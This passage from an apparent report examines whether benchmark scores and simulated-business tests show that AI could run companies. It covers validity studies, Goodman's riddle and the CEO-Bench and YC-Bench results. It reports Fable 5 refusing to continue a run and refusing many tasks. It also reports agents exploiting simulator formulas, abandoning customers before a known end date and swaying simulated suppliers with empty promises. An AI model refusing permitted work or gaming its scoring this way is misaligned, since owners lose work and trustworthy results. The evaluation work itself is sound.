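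Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then switching to a harder standard, the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The dates count against this, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, about ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared and long before Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage also specified that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

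Forrester has a better argument about how hard the tasks in the bet are. The definition Marcus helped to write requires only that an AI match a well-educated adult. If almost no human can do some of the tasks, an AI could fail them and still meet that definition. To show that Astra doesn't meet it, Marcus would have to use the tasks in the definition instead.

Believers can lower the standard for AGI without saying so. Ng complains that businesses which promise AGI within a few quarters usually use a much lower standard than the public does. Believers can also combine the abilities of different systems. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. A more capable internal model found that proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is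 evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it shouldn't count towards the claim that Astra is AGI.

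## Whether benchmark scores show that an AI could run a company

People who trust the trends and people who doubt them agree that benchmark scores are rising, but they disagree about whether a higher score means an AI is better at running a company. If it doesn't, even a perfect forecast of scores, time horizons or Remote Labor Index results would not show when AI will run companies.

There are two reasons a benchmark score might not predict how well an AI would run a company. The test may lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what its makers intended. For example, a tax law quiz meant to test legal reasoning might mostly test memory of the law's wording. Or the result may lack external validity, meaning it doesn't hold outside the test conditions. Someone might reason well about tax law in a quiet exam room but badly on the phone with an angry client.

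### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then discarded most of those that didn't fit. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

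About 78% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, 32% compared the models with people, and 16% tested statistically whether differences between models could be due to chance. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same articles agreed only moderately.

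Some of the faults are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. A business-school case could have the same fault if it contains all the figures a manager needs and no wrong ones.

A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it was, so the review doesn't prove that half of all benchmarks fail. It also left out tests that companies published outside conferences, and everything after 2024.

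In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same one. One popular social bias test ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

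Someone who trusts the trends could take this as a sign of a single general ability, which would also be useful in a company. A sceptic could reply that the tests all measure something narrower, such as skill at answering short questions. Desai and colleagues can't decide between these explanations because they left out every benchmark that required more than one exchange with the model.

### Two explanations that fit the same scores

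The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in 1955. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date are blue.

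Nobody expects the next emeralds to be blue, but the emeralds examined so far aren't enough to explain why. Goodman answered that people have a long record of successful predictions using words like "green" and none using words like "grue".

Reynolds (2026) applies the riddle to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of business questions correctly. This result fits both the hypothesis that it can reason about business and the narrower hypothesis that it can answer business questions in which someone has already identified the problem and supplied the facts. The hypotheses differ only on cases that nobody has tested, such as a shop where the manager has to notice that a supplier is overcharging.

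Another thousand questions of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that the model will do well on them (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A tester needs tasks on which the hypotheses predict different results, such as tasks that leave out a fact the model must ask for, include misleading documents, or give the model an actual shop to run.

Employers have long experience with human managers. They have seen many people who could answer such questions and know roughly what else those people could do. The record for AI is short, and patterns seen in earlier models may not hold for new ones.

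The riddle is just as much of a problem for sceptics. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March were consistent with models being unable to learn unfamiliar games, but also with the standard harness limiting their performance. Only a test with a different harness could distinguish between these explanations.

### Why two sound steps can make an unsound argument

Arguing from a benchmark score that an AI could run a company takes several steps, and different people usually supply the evidence for each. Reynolds's main principle is that two steps can each have good support while the argument that joins them has none, so the whole argument can be weaker than its weakest step.

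Reynolds illustrates this with legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that uses the model. Both findings could be true and the checked memos still unreliable, because the product has to find the documents itself. If it misses a decisive precedent in 20% of memos, lawyers who check only the citations in front of them won't notice, and a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect.

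Something similar happened with real products when companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One company promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The companies reasoned that a tool has no need to invent answers if it looks them up in a trusted database, but they were wrong to infer what the whole product would do from a fact about one part of it. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues then tested the tools under a preregistered plan. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The study came out in 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to current products.

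Reynolds suggests specifying the same five things at the start and end of each step: the system, the cases it handles, the conditions, the outcome that counts, and the period. Wherever the end of one step differs from the start of the next, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter.

Even when all five match, the combined prediction can be wrong. In an invented example, two AI systems each write 100 drafts, and a human reviewer corrects them.

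| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 95% | 70% |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 3 |
| Errors predicted from the average catch rate | 4 | 1 |

The reviewer catches 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%. If the reviewer caught 90% of each system's errors, the higher-scoring system would leave a quarter as many uncaught as the other. It leaves more than that because its errors, though rarer, are harder to spot. The owner of a company could make the mistake of relying on such an average when deciding how closely to supervise an AI manager.

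One way around these problems is to test the finished product on the actual job. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tries a product on 400 of its own requests. Half are about whether a termination clause is enforceable, and half are about how much notice an employee should get. After lawyers have reviewed the memos, 1 of the 200 about clauses has a serious defect, compared with 18 of the 200 about notice. The firm can tolerate a 3% defect rate, so it could use the product for clauses but not for notice.

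The firm can decide this without the model's benchmark score. But it doesn't learn whether the score was a good predictor, because it tested only one product, with one score.

### From a test score to a company that lasts

The argument that a high score shows an AI could run a company has at least five steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence it needs | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
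| From test score to general ability | The AI can handle problems unlike those in the test | Results on new kinds of problem that the developer didn't choose | Independent testers |
| From general ability to a product with tools | The ability survives in a harness with real files and accounts | Results of several products on real business tasks | Developers and their business customers |
| From a product to weeks of operation | Small errors don't build up | Long runs with full records, including every human intervention | AI companies and researchers |
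| From weeks of operation to profit | The AI's decisions earn more than they cost | Audited accounts, compared with those of similar shops under human managers | Shop owners and accountants |
| From profit to a company that lasts | The early profit didn't come from luck or outside help | Survival over several years, compared with human-run companies of the same age | Owners and company registries |

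No single group can collect all of this. A developer knows exactly which model it tested but rarely sees a customer's accounts, and a shop owner who has those accounts may not know when the developer has changed the model.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested on a small scale whether benchmark scores predict ability. They compared 23 models' scores on four common-sense benchmarks with the models' results on eight tasks that require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes. After controlling for each model's size and its scores on unrelated tests, they found that the benchmarks consistently helped predict results on only a few of the tasks, including false beliefs but not sarcasm. Versions with fewer faulty questions were no better at predicting, so repairing a benchmark may not make it more useful. The models were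 small by today's standards, and one of the tasks had only 31 examples.

There is better evidence on the step from benchmark scores to useful products, though it comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and uses automated tests to check whether they have solved them. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the developers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

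The agents dated from 2024 and 2025. METR doesn't consider the result a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to respond to criticism and try again. A harness could give them that chance, but an agent running a shop may not get any criticism until a customer leaves.

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) also found that rankings on standard benchmarks did not reliably predict how well models did simple office tasks. However, Roig tested mostly older open models and was introducing a rival benchmark.

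Tests can also understate how well a product would perform. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as they processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (fragments of words). Most tests stop them much sooner. Agents may also fail a web task because of a pop-up or a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A company that wanted an AI manager could remove some of these obstacles.

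Real-world tests that run for weeks are expensive, so researchers often use simulated businesses, which introduce errors of their own. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the effects of such errors multiply together. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated customers preserve 80% of that, and the grading preserves 75% of what is left, only 42% remains. This figure is only an illustration, because Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb and nobody has measured the effect of grading for the benchmarks he examined.

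The individual faults he cites are more convincing. In one test of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In a test of shop customer service, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether benchmark scores translate into profit, but two experiments with human workers are relevant. In one, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers paid tasks and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Having a model raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks with several steps and outside tools, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.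 Running a shop consists largely of tasks of this second kind, but the participants had only a chat window with limited tools, so today's agents might help more.

Merali also found that better models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using worse models. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the result is good enough. An AI-run company would not have this limit, so experiments with human users may underestimate how well it would perform, although it would also have nobody to stop a bad decision.

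In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured the results of actual businesses. They followed 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya for five months and randomly gave some of them an assistant that used GPT-4. With the assistant, businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly became about 8% worse. Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different advice to follow and carried it out differently.

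GPT-4 is now an old model, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. The experiment still shows that good answers don't always lead to good management. An AI manager would have to choose among its own ideas, and a test of its answers wouldn't measure that skill.

Nobody can speed up the last step, because showing that a company lasts five years takes five years. The company would probably replace its AI model many times in that time, and Reynolds treats a new version as a new system until someone retests it. A long record would therefore be evidence more about how the company is run, including how it chooses and checks new models, than about any one model.

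### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Some benchmarks imitate paid work, which might make them better guides to running a company than exams. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether four of these economic benchmarks measure anything that other tests miss. The four cover professional assignments, command-line work, banking procedures, and customer service conversations in which an agent uses tools. The study's eight other benchmarks cover subjects such as science, physics and following instructions.

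The scores came from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. They covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low effort. The main results depend on only 96 of these, the ones with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu's structural test checks whether any benchmarks form a group of their own. If pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at all of them, a single overall grade describes each pupil fairly well. But if French, German and Spanish marks still rise and fall together among pupils with the same overall grade, there is reason to report a separate grade for languages. Zhu removed the general tendency of newer models to score higher, then looked for such groups with factor analysis, which summarises many scores with a few underlying factors. A single factor was enough to summarise the scores, and the economic benchmarks didn't form a separate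 group under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either the average of those eleven scores or three factors that summarise them. If a model's overall ability were all that mattered, the three factors would predict no better than the average, but they did slightly better. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the differences among configurations and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate with either summary.

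The tests disagree partly because they have different standards. In the structural test, a second factor counts only if it is stronger than chance would produce, and with just 96 configurations, chance can produce quite strong factors. Before the adjustment for release dates, the second factor's strength was 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold. In the same data, however, a small improvement in prediction can be statistically significant.

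The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks are distinct from the rest, while the predictive test checks whether one overall score describes a model well enough. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more, on average, than for the economic ones. One overall score therefore leaves something out, but there is no sign that the missing part is specifically economic.

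All twelve benchmarks rank the models similarly. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People who trust the trends can cite this agreement, but newer models do better at nearly everything, and release dates account for about half of the variation in the main factor. Two things that both grow over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Children with bigger feet know more words, for example, because they are older. If AI-run shops became more profitable between 2026 and 2028, their profits would correlate with every benchmark that rose in those years, whether or not it measured anything useful to a shop.

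*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for individual occupations. Models' scores on the paper's own tests correlated, at 0.67 on average, with their scores for the same occupations on GDPval, the benchmark of professional assignments in Zhu's data. This is encouraging for predicting performance on such assignments, but GDPval is also a test, and neither study included business profits.

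### What result would settle the question

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by how well they predict the ranking of agents on new tasks, though it acknowledges that parts of the proposal remain untested. The same idea would work for companies. Researchers would have many AI systems each run the same kind of shop for the same period, with the same starting money. Before the shops opened, they would use the benchmark scores to predict how the systems would rank by profit, and publish that prediction. Afterwards, they would compare the predicted ranking with the one in the shops' accounts.

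The scores would have to predict profits better than release dates do. In Zhu's data, a model's release date and scale alone explained 46% of the differences in scores on the economic benchmarks, so the best comparison would be among systems released at about the same time. The relation between scores and profits should also hold for a developer whose models the researchers didn't use to estimate it. Gevers and Daelemans took this precaution by leaving out one family of models at a time.

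Each system would need several shops, because luck hides the relation between scores and skill. The correlation that researchers would observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of profit differences due to skill)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and half of the differences in profit between single shops come from luck. With one shop per system, researchers would see a correlation of 0.57 on average. With four shops per system, much of the luck would cancel out, and they would see about 0.72.

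They would also need many systems. If 12 systems gave a correlation of 0.67, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.16 and 0.90. With 30 systems, the range would be about 0.41 to 0.83. Finding 30 systems that are different enough may be hard, since models from one developer share much of their training and tend to make the same mistakes.

A strong correlation between scores and profits across several kinds of business would be good evidence that scores measure something a company needs. A correlation near zero, in a trial large enough to find a strong one, would seriously weaken the case for predicting AI-run companies from benchmark trends. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which a single factor explained 92% of the differences among models on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival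 of models that reason at length. The relation between scores and profits could also change.

Even if benchmark scores correctly ranked the AI-run shops by profit, every shop could still be losing money. To predict when AI could run a shop, researchers would also have to find the score at which AI-run shops start to do as well as similar shops with human managers. If no system had reached that score yet, they would have to extrapolate, and the trial could show only whether profits rose with scores in the range tested.

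## Tests in simulated companies

A simulated company lets researchers test the middle steps of this argument, from a capable product to months of profitable operation, without waiting months or risking real money. Every agent can start in the same market with the same cash, and repeating a test is fairly cheap. The best run of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came before Fable 5.2, lasted 500 simulated days and cost $265 in model fees.

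Fable 5 was running NovaMind, a software subscription company invented for *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026). The benchmark tests whether agents can work towards a distant goal in a changing market. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week, it can use 34 tools without limit to set prices, buy advertising, improve the product, pay for customer support or negotiate with large customers. It can also write programs to search the company's records. The score is the cash left on day 500. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

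### How cash changes from day to day

The daily calculation is simple bookkeeping:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscriptions + advertising inside the product − running costs − investment

Running costs include servers, the computing that customers use and customer support. Investment includes product development, research and advertising to attract new customers. Timing is hard because the company pays most of its costs every day, while customers pay about once a month and can cancel when the bill comes.

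The simulator creates each customer from one of 26 groups. Each customer has a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price, and subscribes if the product seems at least that good. Outages, slow support and tight usage limits all make it seem worse. The agent never sees how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay. It has to work this out from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

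The number of people who consider subscribing depends roughly on this formula:

expected prospects = reputation × market conditions × (advertising × its yield + referrals)

"Market conditions" includes the season, the economy and how many people in the group are already customers. Since the terms multiply, a company that loses half its reputation gets half as many prospects from each dollar of advertising. Unhappy customers damage its reputation, especially when they cancel, so neglecting support one month can make advertising less effective the next.

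Each further improvement to the product costs more. The daily gain in quality for a particular customer group is proportional to log(1 + spending ÷ $5,000). Doubling the gain from spending $5,000 a day therefore takes $15,000 a day, and tripling it takes $35,000. Rival companies keep raising customers' expectations, so a company that stops improving its product will lose customers even if the product gets no worse. Rivals also copy general improvements faster than those aimed at one group.

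So a successful company usually has to lose money first. In Fable 5's best run, the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million.

### Large differences between runs of the same model

The latest version of the paper reports three runs for each of 16 models. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. The table shows those three, four of the others and a fixed rule that uses no AI.

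| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Cash after best run | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 462 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | 294 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 378 days |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 | 500 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 | 500 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 | 401 days |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 days |
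| Fixed rule | – | $15.8 million | 500 days |

A model could avoid bankruptcy and still do badly. Gemini 3.5 Flash survived all three runs but lost at least 92% of its money each time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most erratic of the leading models. It made more than $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events, so the model faced much the same market each time. The difference in results must have come largely from its decisions. Sol averaged $3.8 million, counting each bankruptcy as zero, and that average would matter more to an owner than the best result.

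Reporting the best of three runs favours erratic models. A model that succeeds in a fifth of its runs has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Three runs are also too few to estimate reliability well. After one success in three, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 91%.

Chen and colleagues looked for habits that distinguished the better models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more of their advertising budget on the best channel for each customer group than they would have by choosing at random. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, did worse than chance. The two stronger models also forecast their cash more accurately and used the word "if" more often in their notes, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of planning. Counting "ifs" is a crude measure of planning, and a comparison of five models can't show which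 of these habits made money.

The scores also depend on the version of the test. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports the original results from June, when Fable 5 finished its best run with $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. All three beat the fixed rule. In the latest version, the rule's score is the same, but all three models' best results are much lower, and GPT-5.5 has only $33,000 left.

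All three models are unlikely to have done so badly by chance, so a change in the simulator is a more likely explanation. The change may have involved usage limits. One formula in the paper subtracts a penalty from a product's quality when customers get less usage than they want, while a formula in the appendix reduces the whole quality score in proportion to the shortfall. Under the first, milder formula, an agent might ration its customers severely, save on computing and still charge them a high price. Whatever the cause, anyone who concluded in June that leading models could outperform a simple rule would have had to reverse that conclusion a few months later, even though the models had not got worse.

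Refusals also affected Fable 5's June score. Chen and colleagues noted on the project's web page that one of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 had refused, so the score reflects both models' work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the same thing happened on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long tasks, where Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The latest CEO-Bench paper doesn't mention refusals. A refusal is weak evidence of a model's business ability, but a company managed by a model that may stop work without warning needs a substitute ready.

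None of the 16 models is from the latest generation, which includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra might improve on Sol in these tests as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3's games are much shorter and give quicker feedback than the simulated companies.

### How a fixed rule beat every model

The rule that beat all the models is simple. It charges $12, $25 or $55 for its three plans and targets one group of customers. Every day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group, $200 on improving it for everyone and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It pays for support in proportion to the number of customers and adjusts its server capacity once a week. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising. It does no market research, never negotiates and ignores social media.

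This strategy is risky because, without any revenue, the spending would bring the company down to its $100,000 floor in about 130 days, even before server costs. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 reacted to setbacks by spending less and waiting, and its best run ended with $71,000. A subscription company with rivals and few customers can't become profitable just by saving money, even if saving looks prudent from week to week.

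The rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it in the same market that the models faced and reported the best one, while each model had three attempts. If the versions' results followed a bell curve, the best of 24 would be nearly two standard deviations above the average, compared with less than one for the best of three. The rule also used the simulator's own table of which advertising channels work best, which the models could not see.

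These advantages could easily explain the gap between Fable 5's $12.6 million and the rule's $15.8 million. They are a less convincing explanation for why 13 models never finished with as much money as they started with.

The rule made $14.8 million in NovaMind's market with fixed prices and a fixed budget, so the models' worse results can't be explained by a hopeless business. The models could have used the same strategy, but they didn't find it or keep to anything as good, even though they could analyse the company's records and change course every week.

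Beating the rule would show much less. It is a low standard for a manager because it doesn't adjust to new rivals or to changes in what customers want. Chen and colleagues estimate that the most anyone could make in the simulation is around $2.2 billion, about 140 times the rule's result. That estimate is very rough. They assume that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices those customers would pay, then cut the total by about half to allow for practical difficulties. Nobody has shown that a real strategy could come close. Scores from experienced human managers would be a better guide to what is possible, but the results don't include any.

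### A company with a known last day

The score counts only cash, so payments that customers would make after day 500 add nothing to it. Good management by this measure doesn't require building a business that lasts. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly, then let them all go by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run. Both models left NovaMind with money in the bank but no working business for a buyer to take over.

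Fable 5, the most successful AI manager in the test, kept some of its customers to the end, but it also prepared for the last day. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast the company's cash, based on the assumption that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. The company had $12.6 million in the bank, and the central forecast was that it would barely break even in those five weeks, gaining only about $16,000.

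The agents did this in pursuit of the goal that Chen and colleagues gave them, and a real manager with a bonus due in December might make similar choices. But it makes the score weaker evidence for the claim that AI can run a company, since a company normally has no last day. Chen and colleagues could fix this by ending each run on a random date, or by adding the value of the remaining customers to the score.

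The dollar amounts also depend on how hard the designers made the market. When Chen and colleagues weakened the rival companies, the task became much easier, and removing them made it easier still. They could probably find settings at which most models made a profit and others at which none did. A profit in a simulation therefore means little unless it is compared with what a rule, a person or another model earns at the same settings.

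In the June version, Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day test, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit. This suggests that the models' problems started early and were not just small errors building up over 500 days. But 50 days may be too short for most investments to pay off. Fable 5 was down 37% on day 30 of its best run. Testing a version of the fixed rule tuned for 50 days would show whether much profit was possible in that time.

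### Clients who cheat

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of business, a small firm that does contract work for clients who are developing AI. Each agent starts with $200,000 and chooses which contracts to accept and which employees work on them. A contract has a fixed reward and a deadline, and missing the deadline costs the firm 35% of the reward. Employees become more productive with each contract they complete, but their salaries also rise, so the firm has to keep finding better work.

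The main danger is that about a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the firm accepts one of their contracts, the work increases until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. These clients offer attractive rewards and nothing marks them as dishonest, so the agent can identify them only by noticing that their contracts keep failing.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every contract pays the same, the firm always completes honest ones and always fails dishonest ones. If it chooses at random, and 32% of the contracts on offer are dishonest, its average income per contract is

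0.68 × 100% − 0.32 × 35% ≈ 57%

of the advertised reward. Avoiding dishonest clients would raise its income by about three quarters, before it paid any salaries.

The agent shouldn't take long to identify dishonest clients. Suppose, to use invented figures, that contracts with honest clients fail 20% of the time and contracts with dishonest ones fail 95% of the time. One failure has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which raises the probability that the client is dishonest from 32% to 69%. A second failure raises it to 91%. But the agent has to remember the first failure, and it sees only its latest 20 turns and the notes it writes for itself.

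He and colleagues tested 12 models, running each three times. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5, a Chinese model, came close with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the cost, and GPT-5.4 also finished with more than $1 million. Two other models made a profit, and the other seven lost money on average. Because these results are averages, they are more convincing than the best results in CEO-Bench.

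Half of the models accepted dishonest contracts more often than chance, probably because of the high rewards. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent's notes contained no mention of a list of clients to avoid.

In YC-Bench, how much a model used its notes was the strongest predictor of its success. This is relevant to the sceptics' argument that language models can't run companies because they don't learn on the job. The notes gave the models a way to keep what they learned, and some used them well enough to multiply their money by six. Many of the others failed because they didn't write down a simple and valuable fact. That is a serious fault in a manager, but it is easier to fix than an inability to learn, since a harness could automatically record how each client's contracts turned out.

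The evidence isn't conclusive, because models that keep good notes may also be better at everything else. Researchers could check by giving the weaker models a ready-made record of each client's history. If those models still accepted dishonest contracts, poor memory would not be the main problem.

YC-Bench also found large differences between models that score similarly on standard tests, which gives some support to people who doubt that ordinary benchmarks can predict business performance. But the two simulated companies don't always rank models in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in YC-Bench, but in CEO-Bench it went bankrupt in all three runs, after 137 days on average, while Sonnet 4.6 survived two of its three. With so few runs, this could be chance. It could also mean that choosing contracts and running a subscription business require different skills,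 in which case success in one simulated company would be weak evidence of success in another.

### Suppliers who believe anything

Vending-Bench, an earlier and simpler test in which agents run a simulated vending machine, inspired YC-Bench. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson created Vending-Bench for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. According to He and colleagues, models in that test got stuck in repetitive loops, invented facts and made legal threats.

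Later models have done much better at this kind of business. In the successor, Vending-Bench 2, agents start with $500 and run the vending machine for a year. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 finished with about $5,700 on average over five runs, more than 11 times its starting money. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 multiplied its money by a similar amount, but only in its best run.

The vending machine business is more forgiving than NovaMind. Once an agent has found a good supplier and products that sell, it can make money by restocking them. If it sets a price too high, it sees sales fall the next day. NovaMind's managers must spend much of their capital before they find out whether a strategy works. The tests suggest that models can already manage a business with few decisions and quick feedback, but become unreliable when the results of a decision take weeks to appear.

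That conclusion depends on how realistic the simulated vending business is. Another language model plays its suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier may reward an agent for unrealistic promises. A real wholesaler who gave a discount in return for a promise of huge future orders would expect those orders to follow. If the simulated supplier never checks whether they do, some of the agent's profit comes from getting a language model to accept empty promises, and that skill would be worth much less in a real market.

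CEO-Bench mostly avoids this problem by using formulas. An agent can't talk a customer into accepting a product below their minimum quality, however well it writes. The agent's social media posts are an exception, because the simulator has to judge how each customer group would react to them.

Formulas have a different weakness. An agent may find a strategy that works only because of how the designers wrote them. For example, it might set a severe usage limit that simulated customers hardly react to. The final score doesn't show whether the agent managed well or benefited from a mistake in the simulator, so someone has to read through what the agent did. Chen and colleagues have published the full record of every run, which makes this possible.

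### What happens outside the program

Both simulated companies leave out important parts of running a business. The simulation of NovaMind represents the company's product only as a quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing a product. The agent can pay to raise the score but never has to decide what the software should do. The simulation also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or dismiss anyone.

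In a simulated company, an agent's conduct has few consequences beyond those the designers included. The agent can't be sued or lose its licence, and no newspaper will investigate it. An agent that treats its customers badly in CEO-Bench loses some reputation, but it can calculate that the loss no longer matters near the end of the simulation. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent would obey the law when breaking it was more profitable.

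Some of these omissions make the task harder than it would be in real life. A real founder with promising sales and an empty bank account could look for an investor or a loan, but NovaMind goes bankrupt as soon as its balance falls below zero. Fable 5 and Sol might have avoided bankruptcy in some of their failed runs if they could have borrowed money for a month.

The harness may also have held the models back. At the start of each simulated week, it deletes the record of what the agent has done and keeps only a file of notes. A better memory might help, as it helped Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But when Chen and colleagues ran the models in commercial harnesses, Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in OpenAI's Codex, both took fewer turns per day and made less money. The researchers suspect that the instructions in these products, which are meant for programming, caused this.

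Simulations are still useful despite these faults. A pilot who keeps crashing in a flight simulator shouldn't fly a plane, even though the simulator leaves out a great deal. Likewise, a model that goes bankrupt in most of its simulated runs is a poor choice to manage a real company, unless something specific about the simulation explains its failures. Success is harder to interpret, because the designers may have left out the parts of the job that the model can't do.

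### A better contest

Most of the weaknesses in the comparison between the models and the fixed rule would be easy to fix. Researchers could tune the rule in one set of simulated markets, then test it in another set against models that had seen neither. They could also give the rule and the models the same information about advertising and hide the end date from both.

They could also use many more runs. At $265 each, 30 runs of Fable 5 would cost about $8,000. If a model succeeded in 10 of them, its true success rate would plausibly lie between 17% and 53%, a much narrower range than one success in three runs would give. Running each model in 30 different markets would also show whether its strategy worked well in general or just happened to suit one market.

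Human managers would be the most valuable addition. A run has about 70 weekly rounds, so a manager who spent an hour on each would need about 70 hours. If most experienced managers beat the fixed rule, a model that matched the rule would still be a poor manager, but the models' results would look much more impressive if most experienced managers went bankrupt.

An AI that beat the managers and the rule in all 30 markets would clearly be good at pricing, budgeting and adapting to rivals. But a formula generates the simulated customers, and in a real market the AI would first have to offer something people want to buy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AIs start real businesses based on their own ideas, several of the websites on display in December had made between zero and four sales and were losing money.

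## Real businesses handed to AI

Since early 2025, several companies have given AI agents real businesses to run, whose customers are not simulated. Most of these businesses have lost money. To interpret the losses, it helps to know which decisions the agents made, how much people helped, and how a human manager would have done with the same business.

### An office shop

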